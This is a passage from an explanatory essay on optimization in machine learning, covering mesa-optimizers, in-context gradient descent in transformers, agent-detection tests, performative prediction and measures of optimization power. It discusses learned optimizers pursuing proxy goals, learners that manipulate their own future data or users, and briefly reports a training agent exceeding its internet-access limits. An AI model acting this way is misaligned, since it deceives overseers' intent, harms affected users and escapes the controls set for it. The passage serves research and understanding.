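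Unlike Flint, Hubinger and colleagues can therefore answer the question directly. The learning algorithm does the optimizing, because it searches through possible parameters for ones that score well, and they call it the base optimizer. If it produces a network that searches through possible plans for ones that score well on some objective, that network is a second, learned optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer". The term refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it, and it doesn't cover systems that engineers build to tune gradient descent. Those belong with the hyperparameter search, one level above the training algorithm.

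The two optimizers can have different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. Training rewards it for reaching doors, but it might acquire the objective of reaching red things, which earns the same reward in those mazes. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it would then navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door. Changing the reward during training would redirect the training algorithm, but changing it after training would have no effect on the agent, which would still pursue the objective it had acquired.

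Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, whereas Flint looks at how a system responds to disturbance. By Flint's standard, a fixed feed-forward network is not an optimizing system. It passes each input through its layers once, and its parameters don't change. For example, if we freeze *w* at 2.8 in the one-parameter model, it returns 5.6 for an input of 2. If someone then overwrites *w* with 5, the model returns 10, and it makes the same kind of error on every later input. In a larger network, overwriting a number computed in a middle layer spoils only one answer, but the network doesn't repair that answer either.

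A network with frozen parameters can still be part of an optimizing system. If it controls a robot that puts a vase back whenever someone moves it, the robot, vase and room together form a system that recovers from the disturbance.

### Gradient descent inside a frozen network

A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do this by running gradient descent as they process the input.

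Their argument starts with linear attention, a simplified version of attention that leaves out a step called softmax. Softmax turns comparisons between parts of the input into weights that add up to 1. They showed that one layer of linear attention can change its input exactly as one step of gradient descent would.

The two training examples from the one-parameter model can serve as the context, with 3 as the new input. Gradient descent from *w* = 0 with a step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 1.4, so the prediction for 3 is 4.2. A linear attention layer can get the same number without storing *w*:

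1. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6.
2. It multiplies these by the examples' answers, 2 and 6, which gives 6 and 36.
3. It adds the results and multiplies by 0.1, which gives 4.2.

The layer also subtracts its prediction for each example from that example's answer, leaving 0.6 and 3.2. A second layer repeats the procedure with these remainders and adds 2.1 to the prediction, making 6.3. Gradient descent gives the same prediction after two updates, when *w* is 2.1. Each layer performs one update, but it changes the data instead of a parameter, as ordinary gradient descent would.

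This shows that a transformer could work this way, but not that training produces one that does. To find out, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random problems of this kind, with ten inputs and ten examples each. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions. When they averaged its weights with the ones they had worked out by hand, the loss stayed the same. The match also held for inputs on a different scale from those in training. Trained networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs in a way that corrects for curvature.

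The frozen network in this construction runs gradient descent but doesn't recover from disturbances as training does. Suppose someone changes the running prediction from 4.2 to 10 between the first and second layers. The second layer works out its correction from the examples alone, so it still adds 2.1 and the result is 12.1. Further layers would never remove the error. If someone instead changes one of the remainders from 0.6 to 5.6, later layers fit the altered number, and the implied *w* tends towards 3.8 instead of 2.8. The network's steps match those of gradient descent as long as nobody interferes, but ordinary gradient descent recalculates its errors from the current parameter and the original data at every update, while this network passes on only the remainders. It optimizes in Skalse's computational sense but isn't an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

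These experiments also trained the network directly on regression problems, so it had to learn some method of solving them. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers only to predict the next item in artificial sequences, where each item followed from earlier ones by a hidden rule that differed between sequences. They hypothesized that the network fits a small linear model to each sequence while processing it, and keeps that model in its temporary activity rather than in its learned parameters.

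The theory requires information about consecutive items to be in the same place, so that the network can use each pair as a training example. The standard input doesn't provide this, but after training, the researchers could read the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output for the current one. When each item revealed only part of the underlying state, they could also read several earlier items. This is good evidence that the networks prepare their data as gradient descent would require, although other methods of fitting a model would require the same preparation.

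Later theory has narrowed the claim. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) examines one layer of linear attention trained on sequences in which a fixed matrix turns each item into the next. It proves that, under a condition on the data, training produces a layer that estimates the matrix with one step of gradient descent. Without that condition, the trained layer generally does something other than plain gradient descent. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the learned method may rescale the inputs to suit typical training data, which can make it much faster than plain gradient descent on similar problems.

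*From Approximation to Emergence* also notes that the regression setting "deliberately removes language semantics". Von Oswald and colleagues expected their 2022 results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. These studies establish that training can produce a network that carries out a few steps of an optimization algorithm on simple numerical problems, but not how much of a large language model's behaviour works this way.

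### Does training favour models that search?

Hubinger and colleagues gave a general reason to expect learned optimizers. Good performance on a hard task may require a very complicated policy, and training tends to favour simpler models. A short procedure that searches for good actions can replace a long list of what to do in each situation, so training should favour the search procedure.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that this argument measures simplicity by a program's length and ignores its running time. A very short sorting program shuffles a list until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. In a neural network, however, the architecture fixes the amount of computation in advance. The post gives the example of a network that can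 perform at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Any computation the network uses to compare plans is unavailable for producing better direct responses.

The post allows some exceptions. In a maze with a random layout, there may be no useful shortcuts, so search would be efficient compared with the alternatives. The argument also allows for a model that compares the present state with a desired one and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does. Such a model would be doing control in Demski's sense, and could still be strongly goal-directed. Evolution might favour search more than gradient descent does, because a genome can hold far less information than a brain, whereas today's networks have more parameters than they need.

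Much of the discussion under the post was about the meaning of "search". The post uses the word for a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best, and it names gradient descent as a central example. Gradient descent is an awkward example because it never compares two candidates. A commenter preferred to define search as any procedure that accepts a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. Gradient descent meets that definition because it accepts a wide range of losses. Skilled human problem-solving also meets it, although people usually consider only a few options directly.

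The disagreement affects how to classify the transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained, which take a few steps of gradient descent on one kind of problem. A commenter pointed out that researchers could build such steps into a network's processing. The post's author replied that networks may already be learning something like this, but that five steps would not count as much of a search, since most of the work would be setting up the starting point and the error signal. If so, evidence that networks run gradient descent internally doesn't refute the post, which makes only one type of learned optimizer less likely.

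Another commenter defended the original argument by suggesting that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible parameters, so a random start is more likely to lead to one. The author replied that a network made of a single square table of numbers is a counterexample, because most such tables have no description shorter than the table itself. Neither side had measurements from trained networks, and the author concedes in the post that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic settings.

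### Model and update rule as levels of one system

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nested Learning* that a training algorithm and a model are the same kind of thing at different levels. They describe a model and its training as a set of optimization problems, each with its own data, and order these problems by how often their contents change.

Gradient descent with momentum has two levels in this scheme. The inner level stores past gradients in a running sum, and the outer level uses that sum to change the parameters. Linear attention also has two levels. It builds a table of associations that changes with every token it reads, while the parameters that determine what goes into the table change only during training. In an ordinary transformer, Behrouz and colleagues place attention at one extreme, because it responds to each new token, and the feed-forward layers at the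 other, because they never change after training.

The levels also supply each other with data. The update rule uses gradients that depend on the model's outputs and errors. It then changes the model, which changes the next gradients. Behrouz and colleagues point out that the same architecture can reach a very different solution when trained with Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent. They conclude that the architecture and the update rule form a single "neural learning module". This agrees with the *uv* example, where each parameter is part of the mechanism that adjusts the other.

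Their description of every level as optimization is less convincing. For linear attention with single numbers, the table is one number *M*, and each pair of input *k* and answer *v* adds *k* × *v* to it. The pairs from the one-parameter model add 2 and 12, making 14. Behrouz and colleagues show that each addition is one step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, on the loss −*Mkv*. This is correct, but the same is true of any running total. For example, adding a price *b* to a shopping total *a* is a step of gradient descent on −*ab*.

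That loss also has no minimum. If the same two pairs arrive again, *M* rises to 28, and it keeps rising as long as they keep arriving. If someone overwrites *M* with 100, later additions start from 100 and never correct it. A memory that reduced the squared error of its answers would, with a small enough step size, return to a value between 2 and 3 after an overwrite, because each step would depend on how wrong the current value was. The outer level, which trains the parameters, has this kind of feedback.

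Nested Learning is therefore a useful way to describe when each part of a system changes and where it gets its data. To find out which levels recover from a disturbance, we have to check whether each one responds to its own errors. The paper also reports promising results in language modelling and continual learning for Hope, a new model built on these ideas. Those results bear on whether the scheme helps engineers design models, but they would be the same even if its levels were only a convenient description.

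### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers an experimental way to locate the part that pursues an outcome. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

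Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

An experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three-quarters of the time. Now choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time, and choosing left succeeds 70%. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had enough trials to learn about the new ice will switch to the left.

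A second check tests why the choice changed. The experimenter removes the effect of the mouse's choice, for instance by placing the mouse in a random square whatever it does. Moving the cheese should then no longer affect which way the mouse tries to go. If it still does, the mouse was not choosing a direction in order to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn checks like these into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that agents always make the best choice available to them.

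We can replace the mouse with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to go right. If an engineer freezes its parameters before the ice changes, the network keeps going right, and its success rate falls from 70% to 30%. If the training algorithm is still running and the network still sometimes tries both directions, the network earns more reward on the left and learns to go there. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

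They draw the same conclusion about a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. On this view, simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them.

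The qualification "in general" matters for transformers. A network whose input includes the results of its earlier trials might switch direction when the ice changes, even with frozen parameters. It would then pass the test on its own, through in-context learning.

Kenton and colleagues' test and Flint's can give different results. A walking robot controlled by a frozen network may recover from a hard push, so the robot and its surroundings form an optimizing system by Flint's definition. If someone reverses the wiring of the motors, the same corrections make the robot fall. The network doesn't adapt, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' test, which concerns lasting changes in what an action does.

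We can also apply the test one level down, to the update rule. The rule observes the gradient, and its action is the change it makes to *w*. Suppose a bug reverses every change before it reaches memory. The rule still computes −0.1 × gradient, so each update now increases the distance from 2.8 by 50%. Like the thermostat, the rule doesn't adapt. A hyperparameter search that also tried negative step sizes would find that −0.1 now works and switch to it, and an engineer who saw the loss rising would look for the bug. When we treat the update as the action, the adaptation comes from these outer loops. In the mouse example, it came from the training algorithm, because the action there was the network's choice of direction.

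Kenton and colleagues recognize this dependence on the choice of variables. One of their examples is actor-critic training, a form of reinforcement learning in which one component, the critic, estimates the reward for each action and another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. Their algorithm identifies two agents in this system, because the critic adapts to changes in the environment and the actor adapts to changes in the critic's estimates. If the researcher leaves the critic's variables out of the model, the algorithm identifies a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate, at different levels of detail.

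They also criticize Flint for leaving open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. Their method identifies a part only after someone has decided what to measure. A researcher who includes only *w*, its gradient and its updates will find no agent in ordinary gradient descent, but will find one after adding the step size and a search that can change its sign.

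## Does training also optimize the world outside the computer?

Gradient descent searches over settings of a model's parameters, not over possible futures of the world. This suggests that training optimizes nothing outside the computer's memory, whatever people later do with the finished model.

A model in use can change the data for its next round of training. If a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Traffic forecasts can instead prove wrong because people act on them. If an app forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and it fills up.

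### What does an update take into account?

Whether training responds to these effects depends on where the data come from:

| Source of the data | What an update reflects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed dataset | how new parameters would change the errors on those data | every effect on the world |
| People who react to the model in use | how new parameters would change the errors on the latest data | how new parameters would change the data |
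| The model's own actions (reinforcement learning) | the rewards that followed each action | effects on rewards that the algorithm doesn't credit to the action |

Many reinforcement-learning methods make an action more likely if a high reward followed it, without a model of how the action led to the reward. An agent that earns points for reaching a door can learn to push a box out of the way, because attempts in which it moved the box ended with more points. In this example, training does favour a particular effect on the agent's surroundings.

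How far ahead this extends depends on the algorithm's settings. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. If it is zero, only the immediate reward counts. Rewards from later attempts normally don't count.

### Retraining on data that react

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of models that influence what they predict. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. They describe the world's reaction with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model's average loss on the data it brings about is its performative risk:

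PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

When data change, engineers usually retrain. They collect data while the current model is in use, fit a new model to those data, and put the new one into use:

next θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, and performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk. With a fixed dataset, the two conditions are the same.

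A small example shows how they can differ. A model predicts the same number θ for everyone. Half the people ignore the prediction and produce an outcome of 1, and the other half produce 1 + θ. The outcomes have a mean of 1 + 0.5θ and a variance of 0.25θ². The loss is half the mean squared error.

For any given set of outcomes, the best single prediction is their mean, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + 0.5θ. Starting from 0, the loop goes as follows:

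| Round | θ | Mean outcome | Loss after people react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.94 | 0.44 |
| in the limit | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The lowest possible loss is 0.25, at θ = 1. Retraining reaches θ = 1 in the first round and then moves past it, because a prediction of 1 is too low on average. Each higher prediction reduces the average error but spreads the outcomes further apart. At θ = 2 the prediction is right on average, but half the outcomes are 1 and half are 3, so the loss is as high as when the model predicted 0.

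The loop is very robust. It halves the distance to θ = 2 in every round, from any starting point, so if someone overwrites θ with 10, retraining gives 6, then 4, then 3. The computer and the people together form an optimizing system by Flint's definition, but the system tends towards a state in which the prediction matches the average outcome, not one with a low loss.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the difference by splitting the performative risk into two parts. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its possible replacement, then

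PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + (loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ))

The first part is the loss on current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The part in brackets is the change in loss when people react to the new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this second part "steering".

Suppose the model in use predicts 2 and an engineer considers replacing it with one that predicts 1. On the current outcomes, 1 and 3, the new model would have a loss of 1, compared with 0.5 for the model in use. Once people reacted to the new prediction, the outcomes would be 1 and 2, and the new model's loss would fall from 1 to 0.25. Retraining compares losses only on current data, so it keeps the prediction at 2.

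Gradient descent on current data leaves out the same part. At θ = 2 the gradient is zero, so the parameters stay there. But if the engineer used a prediction of 1.9 for a while, then 2.1, and measured the loss each time, the losses would be about 0.45 and 0.55, so the performative risk has a slope of 0.5 there.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) discusses methods that find the optimum from measurements like these. Such methods work when the performative risk is convex, but they tend to be slow. The paper proposes a faster method that first estimates how the data respond to the model and then minimizes the predicted performative risk. Either approach would lead to θ = 1 here, as would a reinforcement-learning algorithm that tried different predictions and received a higher reward for a lower loss. All these methods use the same loss function as ordinary retraining,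 but they also use the effect of the prediction on the outcomes.

### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the furthest the distribution can move, on average, per unit change in the parameters. The loss has curvature of at least γ, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most β when the data or the parameters change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example, ε is 0.5 and both γ and β are 1, so each round at least halves the distance.

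If the people who react produced 1 + 3θ instead of 1 + θ, the sensitivity would be 1.5. Retraining from 0 would then give 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and θ would keep growing. A stable point would still exist at θ = −2, but retraining from any other value would move θ further away from it.

The loss must also be curved. Perdomo and colleagues describe a loss that is a straight line in θ, with θ limited to values between −1 and 1. Retraining then makes θ jump between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data depend on θ. With a fixed dataset, the same loss would not cause these jumps.

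They prove a similar result, under a stricter condition, for a loop that takes only one gradient step on the data from each model. In the example, with a step size of 0.1, the condition requires a sensitivity below about 0.43. It is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, since the loop still converges to θ = 2 with a sensitivity of 0.5, closing 5% of the remaining gap at each update.

### How bad can a stable point be?

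Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal points lie close together if the data react weakly to the model and the loss changes little when the data change. Miller and colleagues pointed out that their bound on the distance between these points can be too loose to be useful, and gave a case in which the stable point maximizes performative risk.

In one version of their case, every outcome is *z* = 0.75θ and the loss is ½θ² − θ*z*. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ always converges to 0. But the loss after people react is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst possible model.

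Accurate predictions don't rule this out. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) considers multicalibrated predictors, whose predictions agree with outcomes on average within many overlapping groups of cases, not only overall. A predictor can be multicalibrated on the outcomes it helps to cause and still have the maximum performative risk.

Even the performatively optimal model may have effects that nobody wants, because it may lower the loss by making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For one type of coin, the forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The other type mirrors this for tails. The stable model has θ = 0.25, so for the first type it correctly forecasts a 75% chance of heads. The optimal model forecasts 83%, although the true chance is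 only 77%. Its squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

Whether greater predictability is good depends on the case. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that a loss can reward favourable outcomes as well as accuracy, but one based only on accuracy does not measure how good the outcomes are. A school that used an accuracy-only loss could improve its score by making struggling students more certain to fail.

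### Stability without a single stable model

Until recently, the theory assumed that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. This is often false when an institution acts on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026) report in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. Research in Wisconsin found that the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

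There may then be no stable model. Suppose every outcome is 1 if the prediction is 0.5 or less, and 0 if it is higher. Retraining on the latest data will alternate between predicting 0 and predicting 1, because each prediction produces the opposite outcome.

Small gradient steps work better. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at 0, the prediction rises to 0.52 in seven updates and then stays between 0.45 and 0.55. It repeatedly crosses the cut-off, so about half of the outcomes are 1s. No single prediction would do noticeably better on those outcomes as a whole.

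Farina and Perdomo generalized this. An algorithm's regret is the total loss of the models it put into use, minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. If the average regret per round shrinks to zero, as it does for gradient descent on many convex losses, then a mixture that chooses at random among all the models from the run becomes stable in a wider sense, meaning that no single model has a lower average loss than the mixture on the data the mixture brings about. The result holds however people react, even when finding one stable model is computationally intractable. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for finding such a mixture while putting few models into use.

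Farina and Perdomo say their result helps explain why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops, but a mixture can be stable even when its models come from a runaway loop. In the earlier case where half the people produced 1 + 3θ, retraining gave 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125. A random choice among these five models has an average loss of about 26. The best single prediction for the same data is about 5.9, with a loss of about 31, so the mixture is stable. Yet the next round of retraining gives 13.2, and θ keeps growing. The models beat any fixed prediction because each stays fairly close to the outcomes it causes, even as those outcomes get larger.

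The mixture result also concerns stability only, so it gives no reason to expect a low loss or good outcomes.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

*Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that makes itself more likely, and a self-refuting prophecy as one that makes itself less likely. Economists studied both long before machine learning. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, answered that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome always lies between 0 and 1 and depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

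There can be several such forecasts. Suppose a bank's customers see a public forecast *p* of the share of them who will withdraw their savings, and the share who actually do so is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Forecasts of 0 and 1 both come true. A forecaster who starts at 0.4 and always publishes the latest share as the next forecast will publish 0.35, then 0.28, and approach 0. One who starts at 0.6 will publish 0.65, then 0.72, and approach 1. The loss is zero whether the bank survives or every customer withdraws, so the outcome depends on the starting forecast rather than on any difference in loss.

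Demski explored this problem in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story about a powerful prediction machine. A mathematician in the story explains that a learning algorithm won't necessarily converge to a self-fulfilling prophecy and may keep changing its predictions instead. Retraining with a cut-off does this, alternating between 0 and 1.

His earlier essay *Partial Agency* describes the structure behind such cases. A player's strategy in a game can affect the player's payoff in two ways, through the direct effects of its actions and through the other players' knowledge of the strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, which are held fixed. The player therefore optimizes the direct effects but not how others would respond to a different strategy. Performative risk has the same form because θ affects both the predictions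 and the data, but retraining optimizes only the predictions.

Demski calls this "directionality" and notes that others call it "myopia" or "stop-gradients". The last term comes from an instruction in machine-learning software to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating a gradient. Retraining in effect treats the data as a constant, so each update fits the predictions to the world without accounting for any effect they have on it.

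A predictor with a good enough model of the world could also work out the effects of its own forecasts. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) suggested that such a machine might model the Predict-O-Matic as another object that makes accurate predictions, without identifying that object as itself. This would make deliberate manipulation less likely. The bank's forecaster can still reach a self-fulfilling forecast without a concept of itself, by copying the latest outcome, but something would have to compare the consequences of the bank's two outcomes to choose between them.

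### Hidden incentives to change the data

A loop around the training algorithm can make this comparison. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners would change their own future data to make their task easier. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist.

In their supervised-learning test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no variance at the next step, making it easy to predict. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error, so it lowers the total error over time if it removes more than 0.25 of variance later. Stochastic gradient descent uses the gradient of the current error only, so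 it should move both predictions towards 0.

Their reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 but raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The discount factor was zero, so the algorithm was meant to maximize only the immediate reward and learn to defect.

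Ordinary learners behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the step size. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed present performance to improve their future data, even though the loss and the rewards had not changed.

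This happened more often with shorter intervals, because they gave the outer loop more chances to select. A larger population was also more likely to include an unusual learner that had improved its own future data, and the outer loop copied such learners.

The effect appeared even when the outer loop scored learners on a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so benefits from having done so. When they instead used a standard reinforcement-learning method as the outer loop, cooperation appeared only if that loop summed rewards over more than one step.

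An outer loop isn't always necessary. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although the discount factor was zero and there was no outer loop. Their explanation is that the agent tends to repeat its actions, so it learns about defecting mostly from times when it had also defected before, and about cooperating mostly from times when it had cooperated before. This can make the estimated values of the two actions almost equal.

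The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive there benefits, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the first one. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners. The main exceptions were small populations and short intervals between selections. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

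Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news service, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users returned more often if they liked what they saw. Krueger and colleagues trained recommenders to predict clicks, running 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. At accuracies below 60%, however, recommenders with population-based training caused less change than those without it.

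Because the simulation was small and the researchers built it so that recommendations would change the users, it can't show how large the effect is on real services. It does show that adding an outer loop can make a learner exploit its influence on the data without any change to the loss. Similarly, a company that tries several recommenders for a month each and keeps the one with the most clicks is selecting partly for effects on users, even if gradient descent trained each one on a fixed dataset. In the example with θ, an engineer who tried predictions of 1 and 2 for a month each would keep 1.

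### Where does the system end?

The definition in *The ground of optimization* applies to a physically closed system. For a training run on a fixed dataset, that system usually needs to include only the computer and its power supply. The computer heats the room, but the heat normally has no effect on the updates.

The boundary of the retraining loop needs to include people as well as the computer. If the boundary includes only the computer, people's reactions look like repeated disturbances from outside, and the value that the computer should reach keeps changing, from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75. If it also includes the people, the whole system has one target, in which the model predicts 2 and the outcomes are 1 and 3. The loop then changes the people, who in turn help change θ.

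A practical rule is to include in the system anything that training affects and that can affect later updates. If a company trains a model once, publishes it and never collects new data, it can leave users out when it analyses the training run. The model may still have large effects on them, but those effects never change its parameters. If the company later trains a new version on what users did, the users become part of the system.

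This boundary is harder to draw when developers train agents that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. These agents can affect other computers, and the results can become training data. Developers usually run such agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain these effects. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent exceeded the limits on its internet access.

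Anyone analysing such a run has to include the outside services an agent can reach, even if the developer never meant it to reach them. The developer's staff also belong inside the boundary, because they can tighten the restrictions or stop the run, and what they do may depend on what the agents have done.

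## How can the goal-directedness of a training algorithm be measured?

Flint gave no formula for robustness, duality or retargetability. Harris's alignment ratio is a number, but moving the starting point can change it a hundredfold. Other researchers have proposed measures based on how unlikely a system's final state is, or on how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour. Several of these measures can be calculated for gradient descent, but the result depends on choices the person measuring must make.

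### Counting bits

Yudkowsky's measure, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a way to say how much of the outcome space a group of outcomes fills. The formula is

bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

A system that reaches the second best of eight outcomes gets 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

For the square-root program, we can rank values of *x* by their distance from √2. Suppose that without the program, *x* would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 15.9, which is roughly the main part of its basin. The program stops about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ from √2, and the values at least that close fill an interval 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ wide. That interval is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the full range, which corresponds to 33.6 bits. Near the end of a run, the program halves its error every 43 updates, gaining one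 bit each time.

The figure changes if we describe the possible outcomes differently:

| Possible outcomes | Bits |
|---|---|
| All values from 0 to 2, equally likely | 30.6 |
| All values from 0 to 15.9, equally likely | 33.6 |
| All patterns of 64 bits in the memory cell, equally likely | 41.6 |
| *x* always starts at 1 and stays there without the program | infinite |

The third figure is higher because only about 5.4 million of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns represent a number close enough to √2. In the last row, the chance of doing as well without the program is zero.

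*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of optimization measures, uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing. Optimization is then measured in bits, by how unlikely an outcome at least this good would be under the default. A commenter replied that finding the right default is nearly the whole problem. For a training run, the default could be the random starting parameters, a model that guesses, or last year's model, and each gives a different number of bits.

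A larger test can also raise the number. If the default is a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes, getting 90% of 10,000 test images right scores about 25,000 bits. The same accuracy on 1,000 images scores about 2,500 bits, even if the classifier and its training are identical.

The formula also leaves out how hard the outcome was to reach. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest peak among many. If the two landscapes are the same size and the best points are equally rare, both results count for the same number of bits, although the second seems to need a more powerful optimizer. Yudkowsky answered that he was not trying to measure effort, since a problem that is easy for one kind of search may be very hard for another. By this measure, gradient descent can get the same score on a loss with one valley as on a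 loss with thousands.

Yudkowsky also proposed using the bits as evidence, since a highly improbable success suggests that an optimizer was at work. Another commenter pointed out that if every optimizer in question would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, however unlikely it was by chance. For the square-root program, 10 bits corresponds to an *x* about 0.008 from √2. A completed run would have come much closer, so the run probably stopped early.

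### A scratch variable worth 64 bits

In a comment exchange about *The ground of optimization*, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the size of the target set with the size of the basin. This would address another commenter's worry about a target set that contains every possible state but one. With 2⁶⁴ states, reaching such a target would count as less than 10⁻¹⁹ bits of optimization.

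But a programmer can inflate the ratio by adding a 64-bit scratch variable to the square-root program and setting it to zero on every pass through the loop. The variable can start at any of 2⁶⁴ values and always ends at zero, so the target set becomes 2⁶⁴ times smaller relative to the basin. The score rises from 33.6 to 97.6 bits, although finding the root is no harder. The program that writes 7 in a loop would score 64 bits for a 64-bit variable, nearly twice the original square-root program's score.

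The commenter who raised this objection suggested choosing the simplest adequate description of the configurations, but expected the result to depend on what the observer counts as simple. The commenter also suggested asking how many other optimizing systems have the same target set. Many trivial programs can set a variable to zero, so a system that does this would score low on this measure.

A preference ordering removes the problem in this case. If we rank states only by how close *x* is to √2, the scratch variable doesn't affect the ranking, and the score stays at 33.6. The extra 64 bits appear only if the target includes a zero in the scratch variable. *Optimisation Measures* discusses a related proposal, which counts only the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would have done at least as well. Clearing the scratch variable is unnecessary under that proposal, so it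 adds nothing to the score.

### Target sets or preference orderings?

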